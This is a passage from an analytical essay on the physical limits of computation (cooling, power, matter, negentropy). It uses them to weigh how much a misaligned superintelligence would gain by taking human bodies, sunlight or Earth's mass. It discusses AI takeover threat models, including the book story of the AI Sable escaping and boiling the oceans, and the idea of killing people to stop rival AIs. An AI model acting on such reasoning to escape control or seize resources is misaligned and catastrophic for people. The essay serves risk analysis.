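The derivation assumes that errors occur at a constant rate per second. Earley discusses an analysis by Levitin and Toffoli that instead gives every step the same chance of error, regardless of the machine's speed. Slowing down then can't reduce the heat per step below a fixed minimum, so the total number of steps per second can't exceed the cooling rate divided by that minimum. If the chance of error is one in 10¹⁵ per step and correction is perfectly efficient, the limit for a bare Earth at 300 K is about 1.6 × 10⁵¹ steps per second, nine billion times the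 rate in Earley's Earth-sized example.

### Reversible machines around the Sun

A swarm made from the rocky planets would have 32 watts of sunlight per kilogram, about 800 million times as much power as a solid Earth can shed per kilogram at 300 K. Slow reversible hardware couldn't use it all. In Earley's formula for molecular machines, a component produces heat at a rate of 2kTλb × arctanh(b), where λ is the number of steps it attempts per second and b is its speed as a fraction of the maximum. At one attempt per second and 90% of top speed, her components would draw about 2 watts per kilogram. Even if the rocky planets' whole mass were made into these components, they would use only 6% of the sunlight, so matter would be the limit.

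Faster components would reach the power limit. At a million attempts per second, the swarm would have to run them at about 0.4% of top speed. If it could use all the sunlight, it would perform about 9 × 10⁴⁸ steps per second, nearly 70 times the number of bits that an irreversible swarm at the same distance could erase each second. Adding 1% more of either power or matter would then increase the number of steps per second by about 0.5%.

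Error correction would hardly affect such a swarm. It would make additional hardware worthless only if it used 16 watts per kilogram, half of the available power. Even the earlier estimate, which assumes that hardware wears as fast as human DNA, is only about two millionths of a watt per kilogram. That much heat would be a serious burden for an Earth-sized ball, but a swarm has far more cooling per kilogram.

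### Computation over all time

Cooling limits how fast a machine can use energy, so it also limits the machine's total computation, unless the machine runs long enough to use up its stock of energy, which then becomes the limit. For a bare Earth at 300 K, using up the stock takes 2.3 million years if the stock is the deuterium in the oceans. It would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ years if the machine could turn Earth's whole mass into energy, which nobody knows how to do.

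Negentropy is a better measure of this stock than energy, because a cold body that can absorb waste heat is also useful. One percent more negentropy allows 1% more erasures. It also allows a reversible machine 1% more steps, once the machine runs at the speed that uses the least energy per step. Extra processors then no longer increase the total number of steps, but extra matter does if the machine can use it as fuel or as somewhere to put entropy. All the planets together have about 0.13% of the Sun's mass, so most of the solar system's stock is in the Sun.

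A finite stock of energy would not limit the machine if it could keep getting colder. Sandberg describes Freeman Dyson's scenario in which life in an ever-cooling universe thinks more and more slowly and never uses up its energy. He reports Ćirković and Bostrom's objection that accelerating expansion would probably make this impossible. Such expansion also sets a minimum temperature for the background radiation, so a finite stock of energy allows only a finite number of bit erasures.

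Memory is also a concern in Dyson's scenario, since a machine with a fixed number of states must eventually repeat itself. Sandberg notes that to avoid repetition, memory must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of time, as it does in a simple counter. Counting every second for 10³⁴ years would take only 138 bits. A machine that kept its results would need much more.

### The cases compared

| Case | Binding limit | Threshold | Assumption that would overturn it |
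|---|---|---|---|
| Early industry on Earth | Cooling, or power if it runs on sunlight | About 2 × 10¹⁶ W with the oceans in place, or 2 × 10¹⁴ kg of server racks | The machine moves into space or puts its radiators above the atmosphere |
| Swarm of irreversible machines | Power | Hardware draws more than 36 watts per kilogram, using the rocky planets | Most of the hardware is idle memory or spares, which lowers its power density |
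| Swarm of reversible machines | Power and matter together | Hardware could draw more than about 32 watts per kilogram at top speed, and error correction takes less than 16 | Processors must communicate often, so that their rate depends on power alone |
| Very long run | Negentropy | The machine runs for longer than it needs to use up its stock | The machine has a deadline, or it can keep getting colder without limit |

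The first row describes the limit that physics would eventually set, not the shortages of grid connections and chips that hold up projects today.

### How much temperature matters

For Earth, cooling remains the limit even if the computer runs hotter. At 1,000 K the planet could shed about 120 times as much heat as at 300 K, but that is still only five millionths of a watt per kilogram. For brain-like hardware to run out of matter before cooling, Earth's surface would have to radiate at about 41,000 K, seven times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

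Radiators at 300 K could cool an Earth mass of brain-like hardware, but they would have to be spread over an enclosing surface with a radius of about 0.8 au. The hardware would also use 22% of the Sun's output. A machine made from Earth would therefore run short of matter only after it had spread over a region almost as wide as Earth's orbit.

Temperature has a modest effect on a solar swarm. Moving a complete swarm from 1 au to 1.7 au would cool it from 394 K to 300 K but triple the mass of its collectors, to about 7% of the mass of the rocky planets. Power would still run out first for server racks.

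### How much the error rate matters

Error rates matter most for dense reversible machines. Sandberg calculates the largest ball of memory that can radiate away the heat from correcting its own errors:

R = 3σT³ / (nk ln 2 × (ε + e^(−E/kT)))

Here n is the number of bits per cubic metre, E is the energy barrier that holds each bit in place, and ε is the number of errors per bit per second from causes other than heat, such as cosmic rays. The best temperature is an intermediate one, because a ball that is too cold can't radiate enough heat and one that is too hot makes many more thermal errors.

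Sandberg's example has 10¹⁸ bits per cubic metre, a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules and one non-thermal error per bit every million seconds. At the best temperature, about 480 K, the ball could have a radius of around 10 au. At the much higher density he gives for diamond-like materials, 5 × 10²⁷ bits per cubic metre, the same error rate would allow a radius of only 300 metres. In an Earth-sized ball that dense, each bit would have to last about 3,500 years between errors. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula allows only kT ln 2 for each correction, and repairing broken bonds takes much more energy.

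For an irreversible swarm, a higher error rate reduces useful output but usually leaves power as the limit, because the extra processors that check results also draw power. Spares that stay switched off add mass without drawing power, so they can make matter the limit instead. If a swarm kept nine idle racks for every working one, its average power draw would fall from 100 watts per kilogram to 10, and it would use up the rocky planets before it used all the sunlight. Memory that draws little power has the same effect, so matter is more likely to be the limit for a machine that is mostly storage than for one full of fast processors.

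### Using the giant planets

Using the heavier elements in the giant planets would multiply the supply of building material by about 14 and lower the threshold from 32 to 2.3 watts per kilogram. Brain-like hardware would then run out of sunlight instead of matter, even if it could use all the light. A swarm of server racks would gain nothing, since it could already use all the sunlight with material from the rocky planets.

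A reversible swarm could compute about 3.8 times as fast, because its speed grows with the square root of its mass. Getting the material would mean removing the hydrogen and helium that make up most of these planets. Dismantling Jupiter alone would take the Sun's whole output for roughly 170 years, so the extra speed would be worthwhile only if the machine ran for much longer than that.

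## What would each limit make an indifferent machine want from Earth?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, wrote that an AI would neither hate nor love people, but that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) quotes the sentence and defends its conclusion for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that is completely indifferent to them.

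An indifferent machine might find a use for human bodies, for the planet as a whole, or for the sunlight that keeps Earth livable. The share of its computing that it would lose by sparing each one depends on which limit it has reached.

### Bodies

All human bodies together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kg, so their share of Earth's mass is:

4 × 10¹¹ kg / 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg = 7 × 10⁻¹⁴

People now extract raw material equal to the mass of all human bodies in about a day and a half. If power or cooling limits the machine, leaving those bodies alone would not reduce its computing. If matter limits it and it uses all the rocky planets, it would lose at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its computing. If it could use only Earth's carbon, the loss would rise to about 5 × 10⁻¹², the fraction of that carbon in human bodies.

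Bodies also contain energy. Burning the fat and protein in an average body would release about 500 megajoules, after subtracting the energy needed to dry it. For the whole human population, that comes to 4 × 10¹⁸ joules, the amount Earth receives from the Sun in 24 seconds.

In a broader argument about living things, Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. He warns that he hasn't checked this figure for years, but it is close for land. The world's plants contain 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about 1.8 × 10²² joules. Spread over all land, this is 120 megajoules per square metre, or about seven days of the sunlight that reaches the ground. But the Sun emits the full 1.8 × 10²² joules in 47 microseconds.

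Soares replies that the machine can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so the biosphere is worth harvesting if it yields more energy than it takes to collect. Plants and bodies meet that condition. While the machine is still growing, though, its equipment has better uses. In three weeks, a one-kilogram solar collector in space that delivers 272 watts would generate as much energy as a human body contains, and it would then keep working. Burning bodies would be worthwhile only once the machine had equipment with no better use.

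### Sunlight

Earth intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. A swarm of irreversible computers that used all the rest would lose that fraction of its computing by letting Earth's light through. A swarm of reversible computers limited by both power and matter would lose half as much. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares asking for this light to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77.

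The machine could have to give up more sunlight than Yudkowsky's figure, because the Sun is a wide disc rather than a point. The following calculation is original. If the swarm orbits at Mercury's average distance from the Sun, it needs a gap about 427,000 kilometres in radius that keeps pace with Earth, so that the whole Sun stays visible from here. That gap lets out 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output, and nearly all of this light misses Earth. Unless the machine builds more collectors farther out to catch it, the machine gives up 30,000 times as much sunlight as in Yudkowsky's figure. Arnault would have to give up $2.3 million instead of $77.

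A gap alone wouldn't preserve the climate, either. If the swarm radiated its waste heat equally in all directions from inside Earth's orbit, Earth would receive as much power in infrared as it used to get in sunlight, up to 340 watts per square metre of its surface. Sunlight through the gap would add the 240 watts that Earth absorbs today. The total would be about twice the 282 watts at which a runaway greenhouse begins.

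On these figures, if a machine enclosed the Sun, Earth would go dark but would probably become hotter, because the machine's waste heat would arrive as infrared, which Earth reflects much less than sunlight. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze, but that would happen only if the machine sent its waste heat away from Earth. The surface temperature would depend on how much of the infrared got through the upper atmosphere.

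A machine could protect Earth with an infrared reflector 1.5 million kilometres sunward of the planet, where an object can stay between Earth and the Sun. The reflector would have a radius of about 640,000 kilometres and a hole in the middle for sunlight. At one kilogram per square metre, it would weigh 1.3 × 10¹⁸ kg, or 0.05% of the asteroid belt's mass. Leaving a gap in the swarm would not be enough to spare the climate, but a machine that can build a full swarm could easily build the reflector too.

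Keeping people alive without their natural surroundings would take even less power. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing food under lamps would take perhaps a hundred times as much, since crops store only around 1% of the light they receive.

### The planet

Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so the price of sparing it can be large.

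A swarm of today's server racks could use all the sunlight without taking material from Earth. The swarm, including its collectors and radiators, would need 5.1 × 10²⁴ kg of material, and Mercury, Venus and Mars together have 5.8 × 10²⁴ kg. Heavier collectors could use up this small margin.

For reversible hardware limited by both power and matter, the computing rate grows with the square root of mass. Without Earth, the rate falls to:

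√0.5 = 0.71

The machine would lose about 30% of its computing. Hardware that drew too little power to use all the sunlight would lose half, because its computing rate is proportional to its mass. Brains are such hardware, and so are Earley's molecular components if they attempt only one step per second.

These losses assume the machine never mines the giant planets. If it could use all their heavier elements, Earth would be 3.5% of its supply, and leaving Earth intact would reduce a reversible swarm's computing by about 2%. If it settled 100 billion other stars with similar planets, Earth's share would fall to a few parts in a trillion.

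| What the machine spares | Share of the resource | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of Earth's mass | none if power or cooling is the limit, 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ if matter is |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for an irreversible swarm |
| Sunlight, if the machine wastes the rest of the light from the gap | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for an irreversible swarm |
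| Earth, using only rocky planets | half | none for server racks, 30% to 50% for reversible hardware |
| Earth, using the giant planets too | 3.5% | none for server racks, 2% to 4% for reversible hardware |

A machine short of matter would have good reason to mine Earth last of the rocky planets. Once it started on Earth, people would die long before it had removed much of the planet. If a tenth of the energy used to lift rock became heat on the ground, launching about 10¹⁷ kg a year would be enough to start a runaway greenhouse. At that rate, removing 1% of the planet would take more than half a million years.

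### Heat that nobody intends

A machine on Earth reaches its cooling limit while using less than a billionth of the planet's mass. It then has no use for more atoms or sunlight, but its waste heat could still kill everyone. About 10¹⁶ W of extra heat, half the amount that starts a runaway greenhouse, would warm the planet by 6 K or more. If industry started at humanity's present energy use and doubled it every year, it would release that much heat in nine years.

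The heat limit also gives the machine a reason to leave Earth. Even if the machine stripped away the oceans and atmosphere, Earth at 300 K could shed only 11 times as much heat as the runaway threshold allows, while the Sun's output is 18 billion times that threshold.

A machine in space could match Earth's capacity with relatively little material. To run on 2.1 × 10¹⁶ W at Earth's distance from the Sun, it would need about 8 × 10¹³ kg of collectors, 5 × 10¹³ kg of radiators and 2.1 × 10¹⁴ kg of server racks. An asteroid 7 kilometres across has enough mass for all this, though not necessarily the right elements. People could survive on Earth if the machine moved its growth into space early enough and did not alter the planet's sunlight or climate.

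Companies planning orbital data centres today have a different motive. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* says the main argument for them is lower energy costs, because solar panels in suitable orbits get stronger and steadier sunlight. It finds that whether orbital data centres can compete on cost depends almost entirely on whether SpaceX can reuse its Starship rocket as routinely as its Falcon.

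### The boiling oceans in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells a fictional story about an AI called Sable. As The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025) retells it, Sable escapes from its developers and eventually builds tiny, very strong machines. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Small fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and Earth heats up to temperatures that only machines can withstand, boiling the oceans and killing anyone still alive.

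In this retelling, people die from lost sunlight and waste heat, and Sable doesn't need the atoms of their bodies. On the book's website, *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?* gives a broader list of ways an AI could use matter and energy: making more computing hardware, cooling its processors and launching probes to gather more resources. The page doesn't rank these uses, though the ranking determines what a machine would take from Earth.

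The oceans contain enough deuterium to boil them thousands of times over, so fuel doesn't rule out the scenario. Hourly copying would also be fast enough. Starting from a single one-kilowatt generator, total power would pass the runaway threshold after 44 hours and reach 1.2 × 10²⁰ W after 57 hours, enough to boil the oceans in a year.

The copying speed is much harder to justify. Breaking down rock takes about 13 megajoules per kilogram, so a generator that broke down its own weight in rock in an hour would have to supply at least 3,600 watts per kilogram. At the 180 megajoules per kilogram that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for making solar collectors, it would need 50,000 watts per kilogram. Nobody has built a fusion generator that produces more electricity than it uses.

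Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, dismisses the scenario in the Spectator article. He says nobody knows how to build such things and that robots take much longer to deploy than people expect, which would leave time to stop a hostile AI. His objection is strong against hourly copying and any forecast for the next few years. It is weaker against the general danger from heat, because factories that doubled once a year would produce dangerous amounts of heat within a decade if nobody stopped them.

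### Is a small cost enough to kill for?

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system would not by itself lead a superintelligence to leave Earth alone. He compares this to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who could afford a $77 cookie but whose wealth alone gives him no reason to buy one. Similarly, a machine that took all the other sunlight would have slightly less energy if it left Earth's share, so it would need a reason to leave it.

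Trade wouldn't necessarily give the machine a reason to leave people their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this result assumes both countries go on existing. It doesn't guarantee that a trading partner is worth the resources it uses. When cars replaced horses, people sent many of the horses to slaughter. To keep their sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to produce something the machine valued more than whatever it could make with the same light.

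Yudkowsky also argues that companies will keep training AIs to solve harder problems, which makes the AIs more persistent, and that even a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy. He expects a superintelligence to have at least one goal that it can always pursue a little further with a little more energy.

That means energy always has a positive marginal value. This is true for a swarm that runs out of power first, but not for every machine. A machine made of Earley's slow components couldn't use all the Sun's light, so it would gain nothing from the share that falls on Earth, but a great deal from Earth's mass.

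Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in the comments under the 2023 post, estimating that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. The share of its resources that a machine would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight falls within that range, and the share it would give up by leaving human bodies alone is lower. But a machine confined to the solar system would give up far more than a billionth by leaving the planet's mass alone, so Christiano's range works only for a machine that expects to spread much farther.

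Christiano argues that so few resources are at stake that even a slight preference about people would outweigh them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he notes that people spend far more than that on protecting nature and other causes that bring them no direct benefit. An AI might want people to live or to die, but either preference would matter more to it than any use it had for their atoms.

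Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at around 50%. He considers climate damage from rapid industry more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. He also expects other causes to be more likely than an indifferent AI killing people for resources. AIs might fight one another and seize whatever helps them win. A weak AI might kill people because it can't control them, or an AI might want something specific, such as to turn Earth into a data centre.

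Soares answered that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people, and that whether an AI would care slightly was a separate question. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans. But he doesn't count people as having survived if the AI replaces them with a version it likes better.

Carl Shulman, who also studies the long-term effects of AI, agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment. He said that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that telling them extinction is almost certain would mislead them if it isn't, even if the warning served a good purpose. He added that Soares leaves out practical reasons to keep people alive, such as scientific interest, trade, and uncertainty about how other powerful beings might react.

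Soares had also argued that an AI would have a reason to kill people even if it didn't need raw materials, because they might build a rival superintelligence. Shulman replied that an AI could guard against this with few resources by assigning several superintelligent police to each person. If the guards and their equipment used ten times as much power as the people themselves, the total would be about 9 × 10¹² W, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. The threat is therefore a weak reason for killing people once an AI is in full control, but it could be a much stronger one during a takeover, before the guards exist.

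Elsewhere in the thread, one commenter doubted that there is enough material to surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere. Another answered that the rocky planets other than Earth would make a shell one metre thick with ten times the Sun's surface area. The correct figure is about 180 times, so a machine could cut off Earth's sunlight without using any of Earth's matter.

### The price of delay

Keeping Earth livable could also slow the machine down. It would have to limit its industry on the ground and wait for its factories in space to catch up.

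Suppose that when industry on Earth reached the heat limit, the machine had already moved a thousandth as much industry into space. If the factories there doubled every month, they would need ten months to match those on Earth. If it had moved an eighth as much, they would need three months. Sending more equipment from Earth would shorten the wait.

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year, and says that people who expect faster progress should think in hours or days. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose more from this delay than from leaving people the resources they use, but still well under a billionth of everything it could eventually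 reach.

The expansion of the universe provides a way to check that figure. A probe launched today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting reduces that distance by one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of reachable space lost each year is:

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

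A month's delay would mean a fractional loss of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A machine that stayed near the Sun would lose 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by waiting a year, because the Sun will keep shining steadily for roughly five billion years. Greenblatt's estimate therefore holds in both cases if the machine values the distant future as much as the present.

A delay would matter far more to an impatient machine. If it valued each year 5% less than the year before, waiting a month would reduce the value of its future by 0.4%, over 200 million times the share of reachable space it would lose. Greenblatt points out that impatience would also make a takeover less attractive, because much of the reward comes later, and would make the AI more willing to accept a deal with people.

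Competition also gives a machine more to lose by pausing its growth. The table shows how much smaller than its rival a machine would be if it paused for a while but both otherwise grew at the same rate.

| Delay | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1% | 15% | 50% |
| One month | 6% | 50% | 95% |
| One year | 50% | 99.98% | almost 100% |

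A delay could therefore determine which machine gets the resources, even if it barely changes the total they all end up with. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. Greenblatt also makes an exception for AIs that are racing each other and can't agree to slow down. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

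### Where physics stops and preferences begin

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree closely on how much energy a superintelligence would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight, but they disagree about whether it would have any preference strong enough to make it do so. Calculations about energy, heat or matter can't settle that disagreement.

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared slightly about them or because it expected something in return from others, such as aliens. He gives a 20% chance that this motive wouldn't be enough, for example because of a race or because the AI never acted on such a minor goal. That leaves about a 70% chance that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough. After adding other causes of death, such as the takeover itself, he expects about half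 of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction.

A reader who commented on the essay accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. With the rest of Greenblatt's calculation unchanged, the 70% would drop to around 10%. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, also says that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount.

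The form of survival also depends on how much the AI cares. Greenblatt thinks an AI with a very slight preference might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He estimates that software copies might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, while preserving Earth would take more, though probably less than a billionth. An AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources but not a billionth might therefore keep people alive as software and destroy Earth.

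Other disagreements concern physics and engineering, including how fast factories could copy themselves, how long heavy industry would stay on Earth, and how much power each kilogram of future hardware would use. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as arguing that a civilization of superhuman AIs could develop molecular machines or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two, and questions how readily people accept such timelines. If Cotra is right, the machine could leave Earth soon. Slower progress in space technology would lengthen the period in which industry could overheat the planet.

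In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin argues against Greenblatt that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industrial growth. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If he is right, the machine's incentive to kill people would depend less on their sunlight or atoms than on how much trouble they could cause before it had secured its power.
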